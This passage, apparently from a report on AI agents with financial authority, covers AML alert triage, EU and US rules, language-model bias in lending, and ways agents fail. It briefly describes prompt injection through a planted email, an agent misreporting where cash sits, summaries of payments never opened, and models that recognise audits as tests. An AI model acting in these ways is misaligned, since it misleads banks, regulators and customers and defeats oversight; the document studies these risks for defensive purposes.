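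Vendors mostly offer figures on adoption. In a ComplyAdvantage survey reported by FinTech Global, 99% of respondents were using or evaluating AI for customer screening and transaction monitoring, and 98% had a programme for checking their AI in place or under development. The first figure includes firms that are only evaluating AI, and the second includes firms that are still developing their checks. Neither figure measures whether the AI catches criminals.

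ComplyAdvantage also argues that agents can now use sub-agents to check their own work, which it says addresses banks' long-standing worries about accuracy. In the example above, a second agent that independently caught 80% of the first agent's 25 wrong closures would leave five. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same forged invoices, the second may miss all 25. A bank would have to test the two agents together to find out how many wrong closures remain.

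Researchers have proposed a more demanding design. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, start from the problem that a language model may invent facts, give no source for them, or offer an explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer. Their system works in three steps:

- Software collects the evidence, including the reason for the alert, information about the customer, a map of related transactions and the relevant policy guidance.
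- The model must cite a piece of evidence for each claim, and list separately what supports its conclusion, what contradicts it and what is missing.
- The system makes small, plausible changes to the case and checks that the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly.

For example, suppose the model recommends closing an alert because the money came from the customer's employer. If the tester replaces the employer with a company registered last week, the model should be less likely to recommend closing the alert. If it still recommends closing it and gives the same reason, its explanation was probably not the real basis for its answer.

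This is a good way to catch hollow explanations but is less useful for catching wrong ones, because a model can cite a document that exists, respond sensibly to every change, and still fail to detect that the document is forged. Torres and colleagues present the system as decision support, which puts it at the "recommend" level, and their findings don't show that it could work without the investigator.

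To justify letting an agent close alerts, a bank would need to know how many reportable cases the agent misses on real alerts, compared with analysts who judged the same alerts. Independent results of this kind are very hard to find, partly because banks can't freely share files on suspected customers with outsiders. Each bank will probably have to produce most of the evidence itself.

### Why a bank can't easily mark the agent's work

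A bank's own records don't contain the right answers either, because a bank that files a report often never hears whether it led to an arrest or turned out to be nothing. In a proposed rule, FinCEN (2026) says Congress reformed the US rules in 2021 partly to get more routine feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), GAO, the audit office of Congress, was still calling for better information on whether federal efforts work.

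Without that feedback, a bank has to train and test its AI on its analysts' past decisions. In the example, the analysts reported 450 of the 500 guilty cases and closed the other 50. An agent that copied them perfectly would score 100% on a test against their decisions and miss the same 50 criminals. A better agent that spotted some of those 50 would score lower, because the bank's records list them as innocent. The test therefore can't show whether an agent improves on the analysts.

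A bank could ask experienced investigators to re-examine old closed alerts without telling them the original decision. This would be slow, because with 50 missed cases among 9,550 closed alerts, they would have to review about 190 alerts, on average, to find one. It is still worth doing, since the bank would otherwise have no way to know whether its people or its agent judge alerts better.

#### Criminals who learn the agent's habits

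Launderers also look for ways around a bank's controls. A gang can open several accounts, try a different pattern of payments in each, and see which accounts the bank leaves alone.

If ten analysts each miss 10% of guilty cases, more or less at random, a scheme has about a one in 100,000 chance of getting past them five times in a row. An agent that misses only 5% would still be easier to exploit if those cases all involved, say, payments described as school fees, because a gang could use that description every time.

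This objection applies to conventional rules as well. The $10,000 threshold is public, and criminals use structuring to stay below it. Criminals can also learn human analysts' habits. An agent that considers the whole customer file may be harder to predict than the rule that raised the alert. Predictability is therefore more a reason to change how a bank uses an agent than to avoid using one. If investigators review a random 5% of the alerts that the agent wants to close, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one attempt by a gang that repeats a scheme 20 times.

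### Closing an alert, filing a report and closing an account

An agent in AML could in principle take any of three actions by itself, and they harm different people when they go wrong.

| Action | Who suffers from a mistake | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Victims of the crime, and perhaps the bank years later | Usually nobody |
| Filing a report | An innocent customer's privacy, and the authorities' time | Perhaps the authorities |
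| Closing an account | The customer | The customer, at once |

Banks have reason to fear missing a report. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) describes the $125 million penalty that FinCEN imposed on UBS Financial Services in August 2026 for wilful failures in its AML programme and reporting. The firm must also review old transactions. But a bank that reports an innocent customer in good faith usually pays nothing. The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies to banks from 10 July 2027, expressly protects them from liability for such reports.

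A bank that considers only its own interests will therefore set up its agent to report too much. In the example, an agent that reported every alert it escalated would send the authorities 2,375 reports, 1,900 of them about innocent people. The police, rather than the bank, would then have to find the 475 real cases.

A mistaken report can also delay an innocent customer's payment. Under the EU regulation, a bank must not carry out a transaction it suspects until it has filed the report. If the authorities then give no instructions for three working days, the bank can go ahead after assessing the risk. The delay could be serious for someone buying a house, but most people would suffer no lasting harm.

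Wrongly closing an account does far more harm. A restaurant owner who loses her account can't pay her staff or suppliers or take card payments, and another bank may be wary of taking her on. If the agent in the example closed an account each time it escalated an alert, and each alert concerned a different customer, four out of five customers who lost their accounts would be innocent.

The owner may not be able to find out what went wrong. The EU regulation forbids a bank to tell customers that it is assessing their transactions for a possible report, or has filed one, because a launderer who knew about the investigation could move the money. But if an agent has confused the owner with a criminal of the same name, she could quickly clear this up, and the bank may not question her in a way that reveals the suspicion. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but an agent can repeat it for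 everybody who shares a name with someone on a list before anyone notices the pattern.

Cutting customers off from banking also works against one of the law's aims. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its proposed rule, the goals that regulators must take into account include extending financial services to people who lack them. A bank that protects itself by dropping every customer who looks unusual will mostly drop people with irregular incomes, cash businesses or relatives abroad.

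These differences suggest giving an agent quite a lot of freedom to escalate alerts, some freedom to close them, and none to close accounts.

### What EU law will require

The EU regulation comes close to the same division. Article 76(5) allows a bank to adopt decisions that come from automated processes or AI systems, on three conditions:

- The system may process only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's rules on customer due diligence, which means finding out who its customers are and what they use their accounts for.
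- There must be "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to take on, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or reduce the due diligence on a customer.
- The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

Closing an account clearly needs a person, but closing an alert isn't on the list, so the article seems to let an agent do it alone. No court has tested this reading, since the regulation doesn't apply yet.

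Banks that rely on this reading could still break the rules. An agent that searches for news about the company on the other side of a payment may be using data from outside the due diligence process, which would break the first condition. An agent may also record, when it closes an alert, that large cash deposits are now normal for the customer. If the bank then monitors the customer less closely, the agent has arguably reduced the due diligence, and that decision needs a person.

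The regulation makes the bank's compliance officer responsible for sending reports. An agent can therefore draft a report, but letting it decide on and send one without involving that officer would be hard to reconcile with the regulation.

The regulation's record-keeping rules may matter more in practice than Article 76. A bank must record each assessment of possible suspicion, including the information it considered and the result, even if it files no report. It must normally keep the record for five years after the customer leaves. In the example, this means 7,625 records of what the agent looked at and concluded. Han points out that a bank might be able to rerun a group of AML agents perfectly and still not establish why they escalated a case. The same is true of a closed case, so saving the verdict and the model's version number isn't enough.

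A new EU authority, AMLA, will start supervising the highest-risk firms directly in 2028. Sayari (2026), which sells data for money-laundering investigations, expects AMLA to ask firms for the number of alerts, the share they close and the false-positive rate, and to review automated systems and the data they use. Sayari is forecasting demand for its own products, but the forecast is plausible because any inspector would want these figures first.

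### What US regulators accept

US regulators have moved further towards automation, beginning with reports. In 2019 an unnamed bank asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, whether it could automate finding and reporting suspected structuring. The OCC replied in *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019). *Greenlighting Bank's AML Automation Proposal*, by the consultancy Treliant, explains that the bank wanted software to replace human investigation in these cases.

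The OCC agreed that the plan was consistent with the law. According to Covington's *OCC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Automation of Certain SAR Filings* (2019), the bank had promised guardrails that would send higher-risk transactions to people, and the OCC said it would check whether they worked. The OCC refused to relax its rules while the bank tested the system.

The letter is a useful but narrow precedent. Structuring leaves an unusually clear pattern of cash deposits, and the bank wanted to automate the filing of reports. The typical error would be filing an unnecessary report, whereas the main danger with an agent that closes alerts is failing to file a necessary one.

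Still, US regulators are fairly tolerant of gaps in automated monitoring. In 2025 Christina Cornell-Pape, then acting head of AML at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told bankers that they needn't search by hand for structuring that their automated system doesn't flag (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Joint guidance that year also confirmed that banks need not document a decision not to file a report. If they do, a short statement is usually enough. An American bank may therefore lawfully keep much thinner records of its agent's closures than a European one, but this would be unwise because it would leave the bank with little evidence to defend or improve the agent.

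This tolerance leads to what may be the best argument for letting agents close alerts. When banks set the thresholds in their monitoring software, they already decide that nobody will look at most payments. A bank could raise its thresholds until 7,625 of the 10,000 alerts never appeared. No person would review those cases either, and the bank would probably miss more criminals than if an agent closed the alerts, because a threshold uses only a few numbers while an agent reads the file. Anyone who accepts thresholds therefore has to explain why letting an agent close alerts is worse.

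One consideration is that once a bank's own system has flagged a customer, the bank will find it harder to claim that it had no reason to suspect anything. Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026) gives the example of an analyst whose employer tells them to close alerts without reviewing the payments. If the analyst reports this with credible evidence of a violation, it could become a federal case, and the analyst could receive 10% to 30% of the penalty. An agent that opens the payments and considers them is reviewing them, but an agent can also write a confident summary of payments it never opened. The bank could tell which happened only from a log of the agent's actions.

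FinCEN wants to encourage banks to use AI. The rule it proposed in April 2026 would cover their whole AML programmes, and FinCEN states that banks will face no extra risk of enforcement solely for experimenting responsibly with new technology. When considering action against a bank, FinCEN's director would weigh whether it uses tools such as AI that show its programme is effective. French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, has urged FinCEN to let firms use AI throughout their programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in September, when banks were preparing for the final version (American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on it).

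The proposal accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. If a bank has designed its programme properly, FinCEN would generally act only against a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. One example in the proposal is monitoring that fails to capture material volumes or types of transactions. By that standard, 25 unrelated mistakes in 10,000 alerts would probably be tolerable, but 25 mistakes might count as a systemic failure if they came from the agent clearing every payment of one type.

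The proposal is less reassuring on testing. FinCEN shares banks' concern that regulators' existing guidance on validating models is too burdensome and doesn't suit AML. It may be right, since the guidance was written in 2011 with other models in mind. But banks that stop following it will need another way to find out what their agents miss. The proposal requires independent testing of the whole programme, which may not examine any one agent closely enough.

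### The bunq case

The best-known court case on AI and money laundering was between bunq, an online bank, and its supervisor, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB). In 2019 DNB ordered bunq to change its anti-money-laundering practices. Among other things, DNB objected that bunq relied on technology, including AI, to establish what customers wanted their accounts for. DNB expected more conventional checks.

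The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled on 18 October 2022. Vixio's *‘A Historic Day’* quotes its reasoning that the law "has open standards" and doesn't prescribe exactly how banks must screen their customers. The bank had explained in detail how its method worked and why it reduced the risk of money laundering, and DNB hadn't proved that the method broke the law.

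DNB had also complained that bunq gave all its retail customers the same profile, which would make it hard to notice when one of them acted out of character. The tribunal rejected this too because it had already accepted how bunq gathered information about its customers, according to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*.

The result of the bunq case was mixed. On the day of the ruling, bunq (2022) announced that it had won a landmark case, while in *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) the central bank, DNB, stressed the breaches it had proved. The tribunal found that bunq had failed to investigate where some customers' money came from, establish who ultimately owned some companies, and carry out the extra checks required for politicians and other prominent people. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial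 institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* reports that bunq had not committed all the offences DNB alleged.

DNB later fined bunq €2.6 million for serious deficiencies in its AML controls between January 2021 and May 2022, a period that ended five months before bunq won in court. DNB had examined how the bank monitored customers it had itself classed as high-risk (*Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence*, 2025). The fine shows that a bank can have a lawful method and still monitor customers badly, though it doesn't show that AI caused the deficiencies.

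The tribunal decided only that a supervisor can't reject a bank's method merely because it is unconventional. It didn't consider whether a language-model agent may close alerts without a person, though people sometimes cite the case as permission to let AI make AML decisions. Bunq won partly because it could explain its method in detail, which would be harder for a bank whose agent may investigate each case differently. The open standards that helped bunq will also matter less from July 2027, when the EU regulation's more specific rules on automated decisions apply directly in the Netherlands.

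### Alerts an agent could close

A bank could begin with repeat alerts. Suppose a restaurant's weekly deposits have set off the same alert eleven times, and an investigator has cleared it each time after checking the takings. An agent could check that the amounts, the owners and the pattern of card sales haven't changed, then close the twelfth alert and save the evidence it used. If anything is new, the alert goes to the investigator. For the alerts it closes, the agent applies the investigator's earlier judgement to a very similar case, and the bank can test fairly easily whether the agent notices changes.

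Even these alerts carry some risk, because a launderer could buy a real restaurant, spend a year building a clean history, and then slowly add criminal cash to the takings. The bank should have the agent compare each deposit with the original ones as well as with last week's, and send a random sample of the repeat alerts to an investigator.

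## Should an AI agent be allowed to refuse a loan?

A refused borrower learns of the decision at once, whereas nobody may ever notice that an agent wrongly closed a money-laundering alert. In the US and Europe, the borrower also has a legal right to ask for the reasons. A lender that lets an agent refuse loans therefore needs more than a good average record, because it may have to justify any refusal to the borrower.

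### What an agent adds to a credit score

Suppose a freelance illustrator applies for a €15,000 loan. A scorecard takes her income, her years of self-employment and her repayment history, and marks her down for two months without earnings. An agent could do four things that the scorecard can't:

- read her bank statements and see that a regular client paid for three months in one sum;
- ask her for the contract with that client;
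- consider a fact that no scorecard has a field for, such as her dependence on one client whose contract runs for two more years;
- offer €12,000 over a longer period instead of refusing.

Each step could help her, but also involves a judgement that nobody at the lender made beforehand. If the agent asks her for a contract but refuses another applicant with the same gap in earnings, it treats them differently before comparing their finances.

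An agent is still a poor replacement for a statistical credit-scoring model, which tends to be better at scoring. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) describes proposals to combine the two, in which a language model extracts facts from documents and a statistical model uses them to estimate the risk. Any bias in how the language model reads the documents would still affect the score.

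### Why refusing differs from approving

Most people whom a lender refuses near its cut-off would have repaid. Suppose a lender earns €500 on each loan that the borrower repays and loses €5,000 on each default. It breaks even when the chance of default, p, satisfies

500 × (1 − p) = 5,000 × p

so p is 1/11, or about 9%. A lender that wants to make money should refuse someone with a 12% chance of default, even though 88 out of 100 such people would repay.

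The lender never finds out which 88, so a refusal based on a misread payslip looks like any other. A mistaken approval usually shows up as missed payments within a year or two. A borrower who can't afford the mortgage may lose the house, but the lender can cap the size of the loans an agent approves.

A lender could test its agent's refusals by lending to a random sample of the people the agent would turn down. If 200 of them each had a 12% chance of default, the expected loss would be €160 per loan, or €32,000 in total. If only 12 defaulted instead of the expected 24, the agent was probably too strict. Few lenders will want to make loans they expect to lose money on, but a large one could easily afford the loss.

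### What automated lending has achieved

Automated assessment is already normal in American mortgage lending. Han analysed 24.4 million applications from the six largest reporting states between 2019 and 2023. In each year, two systems owned by the government-sponsored mortgage companies handled between 78% and 90% of the automated assessments. An applicant who tries a second lender may therefore face the same system.

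There is good evidence that automation makes lending faster. Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019) that technology-based lenders processed mortgage applications about 20% faster than other lenders, without more defaults. They found no evidence that these lenders targeted people with poor access to credit. Faster lending isn't necessarily fairer. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Robert Bartlett and others, which found that online lenders using machine learning also set interest rates that disadvantaged marginalised borrowers.

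These studies concern statistical models and online lenders, not agents. In the closest test of a language model, Bowen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo suggest interest rates for 1,000 real mortgages from 2022, without telling it the borrowers' race. Borrowers for whom it suggested higher rates were more likely to fall behind on payments later, even after accounting for the rates lenders actually charged.

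However, in slides presented in January 2026, Bowen and colleagues show that this advantage mostly disappeared once they also accounted for the borrower's credit score. The model seems to have added little to that score, which it already had. It saw only about a dozen facts about each loan and no documents, so this result doesn't test an agent's main supposed advantage, which is reading documents. There is still no evidence that an agent's reading of documents reduces defaults or finds more good borrowers.

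### Do language models treat equal applicants equally?

Researchers test for discrimination by submitting the same application twice and changing only a signal of race. Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. GPT-4 Turbo approved or refused each version and chose an interest rate. In further experiments, the researchers replaced the stated race with a name or a city.

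| What the model saw | Approval gap against Black applicants | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 percentage points | 0.35 points |
| Race stated, plus an instruction to "use no bias" | None detected | 0.14 points |
| Typically Black or white names | 1.3 percentage points | 0.10 points |
| Cities with many or few Black residents | None detected | 0.06 points |

Describing an applicant as Black reduced the chance of approval as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The gap was wider for weaker applicants, at 13.3 percentage points for those with a score of about 654. On an average loan, such a borrower would also pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

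Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models from 2023 and 2024. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, and the average approval gap was equivalent to 52 points of credit score. Meta's Llama 3 models showed no clear approval gap, but they approved nearly everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of applications that described the borrower as Black, compared with almost 100% for white borrowers. If an agent did this at a bank, Black applicants would often have to wait while somebody sorted out the problem.

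The instruction to "use no bias" worked surprisingly well, but a lender shouldn't rely on it. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed about 70% of the approval gap and only 30% of the interest gap. Nobody could have predicted which wording would work better. Both instructions were also tested on applications that stated the applicant's race, which a lender can leave out. Applicants' names are harder to deal with because they appear on every payslip and bank statement an agent reads.

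#### Newer models

Models from 2025 show smaller differences, mostly in the opposite direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 made-up loan applications, changing one feature at a time. Five models approved women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often. Favouring a group is still discrimination, and the direction could change with the next model.

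Some of the other effects matter more for agents that read documents. Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2 to 5 points, and two favoured a formal tone. Unlike a scorecard, an agent that reads a covering letter can react to the applicant's prose style, and might therefore penalise an immigrant with an excellent repayment record.

The most recent audit found no clear racial bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on lending, hiring and medical triage. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

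This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a real problem. The lending test used only 12 credit files, each under 40 different names, so it covered few of the borderline cases in which older models showed the largest gaps. The ranking test for lending also wasn't sensitive enough to detect a bias of the size earlier research found.

When the models had to rank four copies of one application under different names, they always declared a tie, and when asked about the purpose of the task, they usually described it as a fairness or bias test. They rarely gave that answer when the applications also differed in quality. A lender should therefore hide its audits among realistic cases, or it may only find out how its agent behaves during an audit.

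Equal results may also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers, tested small open models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The models approved applicants with Black and white names at the same rate, but inside the models the difference between the two groups grew from one layer of processing to the next. Their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

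The researchers then artificially added this difference to the model's internal state. In Google's Gemma 3, this turned nearly all approvals for applicants with white names into refusals, while the opposite change had little effect on applicants with Black names. The pattern was reversed in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The added signal was at least five times its natural strength, so the experiment doesn't show that either model would discriminate in normal use. In a second experiment, which is more worrying for lenders, another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt and produced significant bias against applicants with Black names without ever explicitly asking for it. A lender could conceivably introduce such bias by accident, so it should repeat its fairness tests whenever it rewrites its agent's instructions.

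### Could the lender explain the refusal a year later?

A fairness audit compares groups of applicants, but it can't explain why the agent refused a particular person. Han's verifiability gap measures whether the lender has kept enough evidence to do so:

gap = max(0, evidence required − evidence retained)

The evidence required depends on how much authority the agent had and who is asking. A regulator's examiner may need to see every step, while an applicant may only need the main reasons. The evidence the lender keeps determines whether it can faithfully explain the decision and whether it can reconstruct the process that led to it.

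Han also measures the gap in bits, the unit of information. Suppose eight equally likely chains of reasoning could each have led to the same refusal. Identifying the one the agent used takes three yes-or-no answers, or three bits (2³ = 8), so a lender that saved only the word "refused" has a gap of three bits. A huge log of irrelevant details would reduce the measured gap to zero without explaining anything, so Han treats a gap of zero as necessary but not sufficient.

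Han's four experiments show how this gap can arise.

#### The provider changes the model

In the first, four successive versions of Claude Opus, released over 185 days, decided the same 32 invented cases in credit, trading, anti-money-laundering and portfolio management. The first two versions agreed on all 32. The third and fourth each differed from them in about three cases, and the changed decisions were always more cautious. These weren't the same cases in both versions, so a lender couldn't have relied on checking one update to know which decisions the next would change.

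The newest version also no longer accepts the "temperature" setting that users lower to make a model's answers less random. Even so, it gave its usual answer in 959 of 960 runs. In the other run, it sent a straightforward loan approval for human review because of a single late payment. This is very consistent by human standards, but the lender can't make the model repeat that one unusual decision.

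#### The arrangement of agents changes the policy

The second experiment kept the same small model, instructions and cases, but compared one agent with a chain of ten. Only the first few agents in the chain saw the case itself. The later ones worked from reports, and a final agent made the decision. Each arrangement made the same decisions every time it was repeated, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Adding a "risk reviewer" agent may therefore change whom a bank lends to, even though the bank may intend it only as a check.

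Longer chains also stopped distinguishing between cases. With forty agents, the system escalated all eight money-laundering cases, although a single agent had cleared some of them. This made its decisions more repeatable. Han can't say exactly which part of the design caused these changes, because a longer chain also adds text and model calls.

#### A refreshed model can't reproduce an old refusal

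In the third experiment, Han trained a simple statistical model, rather than a language model, on 5,808 real applications for home equity credit, and a second version on 7,745. Both versions were then given another 1,937 applications to decide. The lender's hypothetical policy was to refuse anyone whose estimated risk was 0.55 or higher, approve anyone below 0.45, and send the rest to a person.

The two versions were almost equally accurate, but they made different decisions on 23 applications. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which was below the refusal threshold, so the old version refused the loan and the new one sent it for review. A lender that had kept only the new version couldn't explain the refusal, because that version wouldn't have refused the loan.

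The remedy was to keep the old version, which let Han reproduce the refusal exactly and show that changing any one of three facts would have lowered the risk below 0.55. Any lender can store a model with five variables, but usually not a language model that runs on the provider's computers, so Han wants lenders to renew an agent's authorisation after every significant change.

#### Repeatable decisions can be useless

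In the fourth experiment, small language models judged 32 of these real applications. The earlier statistical model had refused 12, approved 10 and sent 10 for review. With randomness switched off, a single agent approved all 32. It gave the same answer and the same written record every time, which would look perfect in an audit of repeatability. With fifty agents and normal settings, one model refused 30 of the 32, while a slightly larger model sent 30 for review.

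These results don't predict how often real systems fail, because a bank would use much stronger models and few would use fifty agents to assess a loan. But they show a weakness in two common tests, one for repeatability and one for racial gaps. An agent could pass both by approving everyone, as the Llama 3 models nearly did with mortgages. A lender must also check that its agent separates good risks from bad ones.

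### What a refused applicant can demand

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. These rules make no exception for complicated models, but federal law gives applicants no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

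An agent can easily give a specific reason for refusing a loan, but the reason may be false. Arcuschin and colleagues added one sentence about an applicant's religion to otherwise identical applications. When this changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, only 12.4% of its answers mentioned religion. In one pair, the model treated the same level of debt as disqualifying in one application and acceptable in the other. A lender that copied the model's explanation into a refusal letter would have given the applicant the wrong reason, probably without knowing it.

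Han notes that American regulators' revised guidance on managing model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI. Lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusing a loan, so they have to work out for themselves how to do that when they use these systems.

#### The European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. A lender can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

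Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal. The score in this case passed from one company to another, but similar reasoning might apply to a bank whose underwriters nearly always follow their agent's recommendation.

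The second case, decided in February 2025, began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Providing a complex algorithm would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

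The word "actually" matters for lenders that use agents because an explanation from an updated model describes how the lender would decide today. A lender could use Han's preserved statistical model to show what would have changed the original decision, which is the kind of explanation the court meant.

#### The United Kingdom

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Lenders can now make most significant decisions automatically without one of the three special grounds. They must still inform applicants and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

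The stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive information, such as health, religion or ethnicity. This could be a problem for an agent that reads bank statements, which may show donations to a mosque, payments to a clinic or union fees. A scorecard never receives such details. A lender could remove them before the agent reads the statements, but it would have to do so reliably for every applicant.

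#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documents, and design the system to record events and allow human oversight. Lenders will have to assign competent people to that oversight, keep logs, tell applicants that the system is in use, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

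Lawmakers have postponed the duties on high-risk credit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. None of these duties forbids automatic refusals. The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system, which is less strict than requiring someone to approve each decision.

### Are human lenders any better?

Defenders of agents can fairly reply that people also discriminate and give poor reasons. Human underwriters would struggle to meet Han's standard, since nobody can rerun an underwriter's past decision. Underwriters also disagree widely about the same case, as the insurance audit described earlier showed, and their written reasons may leave out what influenced them.

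The evidence on discrimination by American mortgage lenders is mixed. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data that included applicants' credit scores. Minority applicants had lower scores and more debt relative to the property's value, and race-blind automated systems also approved them less often. These and other observable risks explained most of the difference in refusal rates, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Risks that the data didn't show explained at least part of that gap.

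*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. It also found that automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. This gives some support to automation, though lenders that use more of it may differ in other ways.

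GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap of 1.3 points between Black and white names is about the same size as the gap that Bhutta and colleagues couldn't explain with observable risks. The two aren't directly comparable, because the model saw identical applications while real applicants differ in ways researchers can't observe. Still, it would be wrong to reject an old language model for this gap while assuming that human lenders have none.

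Models also have the advantage that a lender can test them far more thoroughly than it can test people. It can send an agent 6,000 matched applications in a day and find a gap of one percentage point. An underwriter would take months to assess that many and would soon notice the repetition. If the lender finds a gap, it can change the system for everyone at once, though a bad change also affects everyone.

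This advantage is a stronger argument for statistical scoring than for agents. A lender can test a fixed scorecard just as thoroughly, store it cheaply, and calculate exactly which facts led to a refusal. The agent's strength is finding good applicants who would fail the scorecard, and a lender can use it for that without letting it refuse anyone.

One sensible arrangement would let the agent gather evidence and approve loans within fixed limits on amount, price and affordability. The scorecard could handle refusals that follow from a clear rule, and an underwriter would decide the rest. The lender would still have to compare the agent's approval rates across groups. If the agent quickly approves 60% of white applicants but only 50% of equally creditworthy Black applicants, a larger share of the Black applicants face a delay and then a decision by an underwriter who knows the agent did not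 approve them.

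## How do agents with financial authority go wrong?

Approval and default rates measure how good an agent's decisions are across many cases. But an agent that controls money can also do serious damage in a single case. The cause may be its instructions, something it read, or a false account of what it did.

Suppose a company tells an agent to earn more interest on its spare cash. The agent could fail in four ways:

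- Plain error: it misreads next week's wage bill of €500,000 as €50,000 and locks up money the company needs.
- Unwanted means: it puts the cash into a fund that pays well because it lends to companies close to bankruptcy. Nobody had told it not to.
- Manipulation: it reads an email in which a stranger has planted an instruction to send the money elsewhere, and it follows the instruction. This is prompt injection.
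- Misreporting: it tells the finance director that the cash is in government bonds when it isn't.

The company needs a different remedy for each problem. A more accurate model would probably read the wage bill correctly, but it might still choose the risky fund, because that choice didn't come from misreading anything.

### Plain error

Developers train a language model to predict likely text, then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. Neither step teaches it what a mistake would cost a bank. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) argues that models therefore guess with high confidence when a question goes beyond what they reliably know, and that their fluent wording hides the guesswork. Someone may question the guess if the agent only advises, but an agent with financial authority can act on it directly, for example by making a payment.

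An agent called Lobstar Wilde, which traded cryptocurrency from its own wallet, made an unusually public error of this kind. According to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, a user on X asked it for about $350 in cryptocurrency, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent mistakenly sent 53 million of its own Lobstar tokens, about 5% of the total supply. They were worth around $250,000 at the time and $442,000 at a later peak. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes but raised only about $40,000 because the market was so thin.

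Another user suggested that the agent had confused millions with thousands when it read data from another program. The arithmetic fits, since 53,000 tokens would have been worth about $250. The agent posted that it had meant to send four dollars. Its post is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake without any record of what caused it.

A $500 limit in the payment software would have stopped the transfer, whatever caused it. The agent's creator, Nik Pash, instead advised people who want an agent with some personality not to give it guardrails, but a bank doesn't need its agents to have personality.

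### A permitted goal and unwanted means

People who write an agent's goal leave out most of what they care about, because a human colleague would take it for granted. The agent looks for actions that serve the goal as written. In a hypothetical example from TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*, an agent told to maximise yield sends money through high-risk trading venues or deals indirectly with a sanctioned business. TRM Labs sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but the mechanism is plausible.

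This failure is hard to notice because the agent appears to be succeeding. Its login is valid, each transfer is within its limit, and the yield looks good to the manager who checks it. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that such actions can be hard to spot in real time and that the damage can compound while the agent keeps working in the bank's systems.

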